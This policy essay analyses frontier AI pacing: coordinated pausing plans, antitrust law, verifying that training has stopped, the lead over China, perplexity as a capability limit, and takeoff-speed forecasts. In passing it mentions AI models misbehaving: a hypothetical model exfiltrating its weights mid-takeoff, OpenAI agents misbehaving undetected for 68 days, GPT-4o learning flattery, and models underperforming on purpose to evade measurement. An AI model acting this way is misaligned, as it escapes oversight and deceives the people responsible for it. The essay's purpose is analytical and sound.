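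*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is still racing. Amodei's strategy is to lead by example in a "race to the top" on safety, which works better if Anthropic is ahead commercially. Mowshowitz replies that staying ahead pushes rivals to go faster, and that Anthropic's best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Much of their disagreement depends on whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe, which six weeks of delay can't settle.

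### Is it too early to judge?

Defenders of the companies can fairly say that 12 weeks is too short to see a change. Suppose a developer had planned to start pre-training on October 1, spend three months on that and two on post-training, and release the model on March 1. If it decided in September to start six weeks late, the model would come out in mid-April, and nobody outside the company could see any difference in December.

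The November releases are weak evidence that the September promises were empty, because Anthropic and OpenAI had probably done most of the work on those models before September 12. Google and xAI may also have made changes that they haven't announced.

But a company can start slowing down within days. OpenAI halted research runs immediately after discovering the Hugging Face break-in, and restricted Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be too dangerous. Any of the four companies could have postponed a training run in September and announced it the same week. Anthropic disclosed the length of its delay 79 days after Amodei's first essay, and two of the others have announced nothing similar.

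Amodei's forecast that dangerous swarms of agents could arrive 6 to 12 months after September 12 also leaves little time to wait for better evidence. Nearly half of the shorter period had passed by December 5. The next useful test comes in January, when Anthropic's postponed run is due to start. If the company found its safeguards inadequate and delayed again while its rivals kept training, it would give up much more of its lead, and sceptics would find the second delay much harder to dismiss.

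## How could rival developers pause together, and what stands in the way?

No group of frontier developers has ever paused together. The most detailed plan for how they could is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, published in September 2023, six months after an open letter asked every lab to stop at once. Under the plan, companies would pause every time a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, and only then. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

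### A pause that starts with a failed test

The plan has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the result and stop work on their own similar models.
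4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. The companies resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research, since that research could help others build the same ability. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants not to release the weights of frontier models.

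Suppose company A tests a half-trained model on March 1 and finds that it can break into most banks. A halts the run that day and warns B and C. B is training a model of the same size by the same methods, so it stops too. C's model is a tenth of the size, and C says it isn't similar to A's. The plan suggests criteria for similarity (architecture, size, training data and computing power) but no cut-off, so it can't settle the dispute. It also doesn't specify how bad a result must be to count as a failure. A low threshold would keep stopping the industry for minor problems, and a high one could let a dangerous model through.

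Events in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how long most of the steps would take.

| Step | Closest case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test | OpenAI's first hacking tests on Astra | A few days |
| 2. Stop own work | OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Within a day |
| 3. Rivals stop | None | Unknown |
| 4. Investigate | Confirming that Astra was Critical | 25 days |
| 5. Resume | Settling the terms of Fable 5's return | 18 days |

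Delays in the last two steps cost the companies money but do little other harm, because the dangerous work has already stopped. Delays in the first three are worse, since the work continues in the meantime. The third step would probably lose the most time. An email reaches a rival in seconds, but the rival then has to decide whether its model is similar enough, whether it believes the test, and whether everyone else is stopping too. Companies could settle much of this by agreeing on the tests and thresholds before anyone fails.

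Alaga and Schuett acknowledged other weaknesses in their plan. During a pause, developers might keep improving their methods on small models, and all the gains could arrive at once when large training runs restarted. Some safety training also makes models more capable, so even safety research could speed up development. Companies could also abuse the plan, since one that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and the leader might trigger one to hold the others back. They hoped that open testing and whistleblower schemes would make such abuse risky.

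### Four ways to bind the companies

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ mainly in who can make a company stop.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | A company can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through a contract | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
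| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | Companies must trust it with decisions worth billions |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

The paper ranked every other version above the voluntary one. It described the mutual auditor as close to the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, and recommended an eventual legal requirement. In the meantime, it suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, then a new industry body, make pausing a condition of membership.

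The voluntary version had something close to a trial in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted its work on Astra and announced it the next day. The first two steps therefore worked and every rival had notice, but none is known to have stopped similar work in response. Anthropic may have been right that it had no need to pause, but it was judging its own models with a great deal of money at stake. A mutual auditor would have made that judgement instead.

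### Competition

A company may want everyone to pause but still prefer to continue its own work, whatever its rivals do. Suppose that companies A and B are equally advanced and that each can either pause for six months or continue. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for A, counting both profit and safety. B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the companies do | A's score without checks | A's score with checks |
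|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 |
| A continues, B pauses | 8 | 5 |
| A pauses, B continues | 2 | 3 |
| Both continue | 4 | 4 |

Without checks, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by continuing whether B pauses (8 against 6) or continues (4 against 2). The same is true for B, so both continue and score 4, though both would prefer the 6 they could get by pausing together.

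Now suppose inspectors would discover a secret training run within three weeks. The honest company would then resume work, and the cheat would pay a large fine. A now scores only 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A loses three weeks instead of six months, so A's score in that case rises from 2 to 3. A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but should still continue if B continues. With these scores, A does better by pausing if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause.

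Checks therefore make a joint pause possible but do not guarantee it, because each company still has to expect the others to take part. That becomes harder to expect as the number of companies grows. If a company has three rivals and each is independently 80% likely to pause, the chance that all three do is about 51%.

Anthropic took almost exactly this position in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can design its own successors without human help. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. It thought that pausing alone would only change which developer was ahead, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

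The dilemma is probably less severe for short pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed a training run, without any promise that rivals would do the same. A delay of a few weeks does a company relatively little harm, while another incident like the one at Hugging Face could do it a lot. Companies can also reduce the harm by planning for pauses. Alaga and Schuett recommend having other work ready for the idle chips and not promising customers a release date. A six-month pause would be much harder to make up for, so that is when companies would most need assurance that their rivals would pause too.

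### Antitrust law

American competition law could make an agreement to pause illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their purpose. A coordinated pause would be an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it the same way.

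Felstead, a competition law researcher, finds that the risk depends on the version:

- Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because each company decides alone and there is no agreement to punish.
- A formal pausing agreement carries the most.
- Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- A legal requirement would largely remove the problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

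The commitments, warnings, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective by reassuring rivals would also be legally dangerous, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense under antitrust law. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government approved of the pause.

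Altman seems less worried, having said in September that OpenAI didn't need an exemption from competition law before it addressed safety. His view is compatible with Felstead's analysis, under which a company can still delay its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each done. The legal risk begins when one company's delay depends on a promise from another. The lack of an exemption therefore doesn't justify doing nothing, but companies might need one for a long joint pause.

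Alaga and Schuett suggest ways around the problem. Companies could each commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, or warn rivals about a dangerous ability without saying how they plan to respond. An auditor could also pass on the warnings. These precautions lower the legal risk, but they also give companies less assurance that their rivals will pause, because no company has promised the others anything.

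The government could reduce the uncertainty fairly easily. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants the guidance to say when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it automatically. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution, though he thinks it is the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. The guidance or the law would have to be in place before an emergency, since neither is likely to be completed within days.

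### Checking that everyone has stopped

Anyone can check that a company has withdrawn a public model by trying to use it. A pause in training is much harder to confirm, because training happens inside data centres that also serve customers. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers, which can look like ordinary use from outside. An inspector who saw only that the chips were busy would therefore learn little about whether training had paused.

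To confirm a training pause, outsiders would have to observe several things:

- which data centres the company owns or rents, and what each large group of chips is doing
- whether the weights of the paused model have changed
- whether staff have started a similar model under another name
- what researchers and managers say when inspectors question them in private

Alaga and Schuett suggest checking a model's weights with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if any number in the file changes. If an auditor records the fingerprint of the model it tested, a cloud company can later confirm that its servers are running the same model. This matters because the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested before its launch differed from the one OpenAI released. Inspectors would still need the other evidence, because a fingerprint can't reveal a model that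 nobody has declared.

The authors also suggest that cloud companies write pauses into their contracts and cut off customers who violate them. That would be much less effective against a developer such as Google, which owns its data centres. Their proposal otherwise relies on whistleblowers and on outsiders with the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and they would be well placed to find most of this evidence. METR comes closest to being a mutual auditor. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought METR, then called ARC Evals, was the only organisation that could do the job, and it now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But its access is much narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic, and it can't order either company to stop. Google and xAI have not named any embedded evaluators, so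 Anthropic and OpenAI could each be confident about the other and still know nothing about two of their main rivals.

### China and the length of the lead

Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead comes down to simple arithmetic if China keeps its pace:

months of lead lost = months of slower work × share of normal speed given up

If American companies work at half speed for twelve months, they make six months of progress while Chinese companies make twelve. This shortens the American lead by six months, which would eliminate a six-month lead and halve a one-year lead.

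If democracies slowed down alone, the time they could gain would be limited by their lead over China. Amodei estimated that lead at 6 to 12 months, so they could gain a year at most, while he hoped for a year or two. To gain more than a year, they would need either a longer lead or China's agreement.

Anthropic has argued for a longer lead over China, saying that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in 12 to 24 months if they stop Chinese companies from evading chip export controls and from training their models on the outputs of American ones. If Chinese developers rely heavily on this copying, a pause by American developers would also slow them down somewhat, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause.

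Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage over China is better measured in computing power than in months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments running at once, so the United States could slow down now and still be able to move faster than China later. Parrack considers how this might fail, for example if export controls collapsed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart. If four American companies each had a quarter of the country's chips, each would have only a little over twice as many as the Chinese project.

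*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's view that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. No plausible lead is that long, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

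Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long alignment will take. Democracies might manage without China's cooperation if alignment takes one extra year, but they could not if it takes ten, however many chips they have. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, which is a reason to start talking to China now.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, chip controls to hold Chinese companies back, and fear of the Communist Party's reaction to give those companies less reason to build frontier language models. The last argument is weaker now that Chinese developers make advanced models such as Kimi K3. The first still holds for a pause of a few weeks.

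Before the American and Chinese governments met to discuss AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to begin discussing ways to moderate the speed of development, though it didn't expect a treaty. Bessent, who publicly opposes a pause, was due to lead the American side. The White House has since pursued a hotline for AI incidents, which could help with the third step of a coordinated pause by letting one country warn the other about a dangerous ability.

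### The pacing proposals of 2026

In its June essay, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic left these questions open and promised to spend the following months discussing them with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

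By September, Amodei preferred pacing to a pause. In his November essay, he outlined a law that would enforce part of his three-step plan. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic has also set itself a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Judging by OpenAI's tests of Astra, two weeks is long enough to raise concerns about a model but too short to confirm them.

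Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

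Amodei's speed limits would slow companies throughout development, while Altman and Brockman's limits would let them race until they reached a ceiling. A ceiling could still discourage racing, because the first company to reach it would have to wait while its rivals caught up. But it would work only if everyone could tell when a model had reached it.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI wants to measure progress towards the ceiling with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

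perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct tokens)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the next four tokens in a sentence, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call pre-training loss. The two always rise and fall together.

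Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. He wrote that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, so progress on prediction should show how fast AI as a whole is advancing. He published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. He proposed that labs adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that no lab cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

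The proposal might carry less legal risk than a contract because each lab would adopt the limits individually. Perplexity also tracks progress better than computing power does, because companies keep finding ways to build better models with the same number of chips. A METR employee made this point among the reactions in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing. Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate for one of several measures.

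Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

The most serious is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on a capability index were 130, 133 and 140. Comparing two OpenAI models gives an even stranger result:

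| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

An agreement among companies not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' curves fall but not the loss values themselves. A common limit would need a common test run by somebody independent.

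The third objection is that a limit on loss would encourage a shift towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. GPT-4o, for example, learned to flatter its users through reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models followed the same pattern, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, so the best score on the same capability index would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14. Ivanov warns that the pattern may not carry over, especially if companies that could no longer improve pre-training put all their effort into other methods.

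Perplexity still has some use despite these objections, because even halving the speed of AI progress would be a big achievement. But the objections are good reasons not to rely on it alone, and Pachocki proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear, but they may be harder to measure, particularly if a model performs badly on purpose. Kaplan offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI and Kaplan's company took only 12 days to exchange figures they had previously kept private, which is encouraging, but they have not agreed on a limit.

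### Triggers, enforcers and deadlines

To start a joint pause on time, companies need to know what triggers it, who can enforce it and when the rules take effect, but the proposals do not specify most of this.

| Proposal | Trigger | Enforcer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, 2023 | A failed test, with no threshold set | The auditor | None |
| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | Left open | Left open | None |
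| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | No specific trigger | Evaluators verify; governments would have to support limits | Immediate for Anthropic's evaluators only |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | A new frontier model | Anthropic itself | Wait of 14 days |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | A capability limit, with no figure set | None named | None |

Alaga and Schuett's plan is the clearest about who would enforce it, but it can't start until somebody sets the threshold. Only Anthropic's waiting period sets a numerical limit that a company could violate, and it applies to Anthropic alone. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman also don't say what would happen to a lab that ignored the limits.

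OpenAI could specify some of these missing details on its own. It has already published its loss figures, so it could say how low the loss could fall before it would stop and check whether people could still monitor its models. It could also ask METR, which is already examining its largest reinforcement learning run, to announce when the loss reached that limit. Its rivals would then have a specific limit to accept, criticise or improve.

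## Which responses would fit into a fast, moderate or slow takeoff?

In a takeoff lasting two days, a developer could reverse an obvious fault, and a government could withdraw a model if officials had already decided to do so. Six months would be enough for most rollbacks, a government-ordered withdrawal and probably a signed accord, but rivals could achieve a working joint pause only if they had prepared much of it beforehand. Twenty years would be enough for all four responses, provided the companies kept their promises that long.

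### Two days, six months and twenty years

These windows stand for Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow takeoffs. The table compares them with the times that developers and governments have actually taken.

| Response | Two days | Six months | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback or similar reversal | Only if the fault is obvious (16 hours for Grok's posts, 5 days for GPT-4o) | Usually (30 to 44 days for Claude's routing error) | Yes |
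| Withdrawal ordered by a government | Only if officials have already decided (under 5 hours to carry out, 3 to 4 days in all) | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary accord | No (17 days at the very least) | Probably time to sign, often not to carry out | Yes, if it lasts |
| Working joint pause | No | Only with a lot of preparation | Enough time, but no precedent |

A remedy can stop working long before a takeoff ends, so even these windows may overstate the time available. Suppose a takeoff lasts six months, and one weekend in the first month a model copies its weights to computers its developer can't reach. A rollback on Monday would come too late to contain the model, even though about five months of the takeoff remained.

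Rollbacks and withdrawals are also less effective against a takeoff than might be expected from their speed, because a company can keep using its models internally to build the next ones. Anthropic could still largely do this under the order against Fable 5.

There has never been a joint pause, so the time needed to arrange one can only be estimated. A rough estimate adds the time to sign an accord (17 to 78 days in the two White House cases) to the time to give access to evaluators who could check compliance (33 days at Anthropic, 65 at OpenAI). The total is 50 to 143 days. Both figures are under six months, but the longer one leaves only about 40 days of that period for the pause to do any good. Both figures are optimistic, because neither accord required anyone to pause or included a Chinese developer.

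In a slow takeoff lasting twenty years, the difficulty would be keeping an agreement in force. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after 29 months, about an eighth of that time. Companies and governments would change leaders, and some of today's developers might no longer exist. An agreement that depends on the goodwill of six chief executives would probably not survive these changes, so the companies and governments would need to use the extra time to turn it into law.

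### How much models improve during a response

A response that takes 78 days has to deal with the models of day 78, which may be much better than those of day 1. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much better. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

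If the trend continues, the horizon grows during a response of *t* days by this factor:

growth = 2^(*t* ÷ 110)

A response of 65 days, for example, lasts 0.59 of a doubling, and 2^0.59 is about 1.5.

| What took this long | Days | Growth in the horizon | 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from launch to shutdown | 4 | 1.03 times | 28 hours |
| OpenAI's agreements with evaluators | 65 | 1.5 times | 41 hours |
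| White House commitments of 2023 | 78 | 1.6 times | 44 hours |
| Deadline for the frameworks promised in Seoul | 265 | 5.3 times | 143 hours |

The models barely change over the four days. Over the 265 days, the tasks they can do grow from ones that would take a person most of a working week to ones that would take three and a half weeks, so rules that companies began writing for the earlier models would come into force for the more capable ones.

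The trend fits neither a two-day takeoff nor a twenty-year one. In two days the horizon would grow by about 1%, so a takeoff that short would require a sudden and enormous acceleration. In twenty years the horizon would double about 66 times, to a task that would take a person far longer than the age of the universe, so a slow takeoff would require the trend to flatten or to stop mattering much outside software.

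### If each doubling is quicker than the last

A steady doubling time leaves out the feedback at the centre of Bostrom's argument, in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. A simple way to include it is to let each doubling take a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and *r* is 0.8, the one after it takes 2.9 months, then 2.3, then 1.8. The total is a geometric series:

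3.6 + 3.6*r* + 3.6*r*² + … = 3.6 ÷ (1 − *r*) months

All the remaining doublings fit into 18 months if *r* is 0.8, or 7.2 months if it is 0.5. An infinite number of doublings can't happen, because chips, electricity and experiments would impose limits first. The totals are still useful as rough deadlines, since a response that takes longer than the whole series can't finish during the takeoff.

The 265 days allowed for the Seoul frameworks are about 8.7 months. At *r* = 0.8, they would take nearly half of the 18 months, and the horizon would double about three times in that period. At *r* = 0.5, the takeoff would end before the deadline.

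When the response begins also matters. At *r* = 0.5, companies that needed 78 days to agree would have to start talking within the first 4.6 months. After five doublings, all the remaining doublings would fit into about a week. A five-day rollback would then be nearly as slow, relative to the pace of events, as a treaty is now.

Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it might change. If the difficulty of research grew faster than AI's ability to do it, *r* would be greater than 1 and each doubling would take longer than the last.

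### Why the time horizon is only a proxy

A time horizon measures how well models perform on a particular set of tasks, so it's only a proxy for a takeoff. A model could have a thousand-hour horizon on programming tasks and still be unable to run a research laboratory.

Models did much worse on some tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly found that the measured acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

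Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

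The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% error would put growth over 265 days between 4.6 and 6.4 times, instead of 5.3. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

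Companies' own data are a bigger challenge to the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data on how well AI does real work inside OpenAI and Google. It compares models' horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the METR-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The paper also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

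Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam had to estimate the horizons from a general capability index, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. He also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But a 33-fold gap is too large to ignore, so the doubling arithmetic is best read as an estimate of how fast AI is progressing on tidy, checkable work. A takeoff would also require untidy work that is harder to check.

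### Forecasts of a fast takeoff

Forethought, a research organisation, made one of the more careful attempts to estimate takeoff speed in 2025. It considered a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over all the work of AI research and improves itself through better algorithms, without needing more chips. Its model had three uncertain inputs:

- how much faster software would improve as soon as AI did all the research (2 to 32 times)
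- how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of total research effort (0.4 to 3.6, where anything above 1 makes progress accelerate)
- how far software could improve before reaching its limits (6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates)

Forethought sampled many random combinations of values from these ranges and estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The method is clear, but the ranges are largely guesses, so the percentages mostly reflect its researchers' judgement. At three times the normal speed, 234 days' worth of ordinary progress would happen during a 78-day negotiation. At ten times, more than two years' worth would.

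METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

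A week later, Forethought's Tom Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. He splits the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI does more research work, more work produces more useful research, and more useful research makes AI more capable. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but that a shortage of chips for experiments could still weaken the second. He concludes that whether progress keeps accelerating "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects automation to make progress two to three times faster, and says "we can't handle that".

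The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months, which happens to match the total for *r* = 0.8. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

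After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

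According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

Even these forecasts predict takeoffs lasting months or a few years. They offer little support for a two-day takeoff, although the last part of an accelerating takeoff could be that quick.

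### The case for slow change

The best-known argument for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. It distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and from getting people to adopt those products and reorganise their work. The later steps are limited by how quickly people and institutions can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

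In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and explained why it's hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that he still thinks the normal technology framework is correct, unless and until there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

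Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, in which the share of tasks at the highest level of automation was still 0%. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating them, and that automating every task wouldn't automate the whole process or necessarily speed up progress. He cites software as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they ship products only moderately faster and still need people. He expects humans to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

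This argument is partly about how quickly organisations adopt AI, whereas the forecasts of a fast takeoff are about how quickly AI improves inside a company. A company could go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a year while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the previous year's model. The speed inside the company matters more for developers who have to stop a dangerous system, and METR's evidence of a twofold acceleration there counts against the slow view. But Narayanan's objection still matters, because METR measured faster progress on capability scores, which favour tasks with clear answers. A takeoff of months to a few years therefore looks more plausible than either extreme, and the choice of response also makes the biggest difference in that case.

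### Do crises make institutions faster?

Past durations may overstate how long agreement would take in an emergency, because people hurry. Seven companies took 78 days to agree on the White House commitments in 2023, when there was no crisis. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, six leaders signed an accord 17 days after several of them had endorsed a slower pace. If a crisis could reliably cut the time to reach agreement from 78 days to 17, the horizon would grow by 11% during the talks instead of 64%.

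Amodei also thinks fear is speeding up politics. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that Congress can take several years to act and that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. But he says the visible risks and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to action, so they could adopt sensible policies "much faster than usual".

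The record partly supports the idea that people act faster in a crisis. Officials decided within about a day to withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI restricted Astra within a day of concluding that it might be too dangerous. But people speed up only after they know about the crisis, and OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for 68 days before the company's security team recognised the danger.

In the hypothetical password leak from the start, three rivals had 60 hours to respond but needed 92. If panic had halved the time they spent deciding and agreeing, they would still have needed 63 hours, 30 of them for detection.

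Haste can also make agreements weaker. The September accord came quickly partly because it does not require anyone to stop. A crisis probably makes a first agreement faster, but thresholds, inspections and penalties would still take time to settle.

### Would anyone recognise the start?

The other, stronger objection is that a takeoff may start long before anyone measures it. In November 2026, METR published an estimate comparing Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress before then. If the faster progress began in October 2025, outsiders waited about 13 months for an independent measurement of it. That is longer than all the doublings would take at *r* = 0.5.

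Some delay is unavoidable because the speed of progress is hard to measure over a short time. Suppose that the best score on a capability index normally rises by 14 points a year, and that each score could be wrong by up to 3 points. If the pace suddenly doubled, the best score would be only 1.2 points above the old trend after a month. It would take nearly three months for the difference to exceed the possible error, and careful observers would want more than one result.

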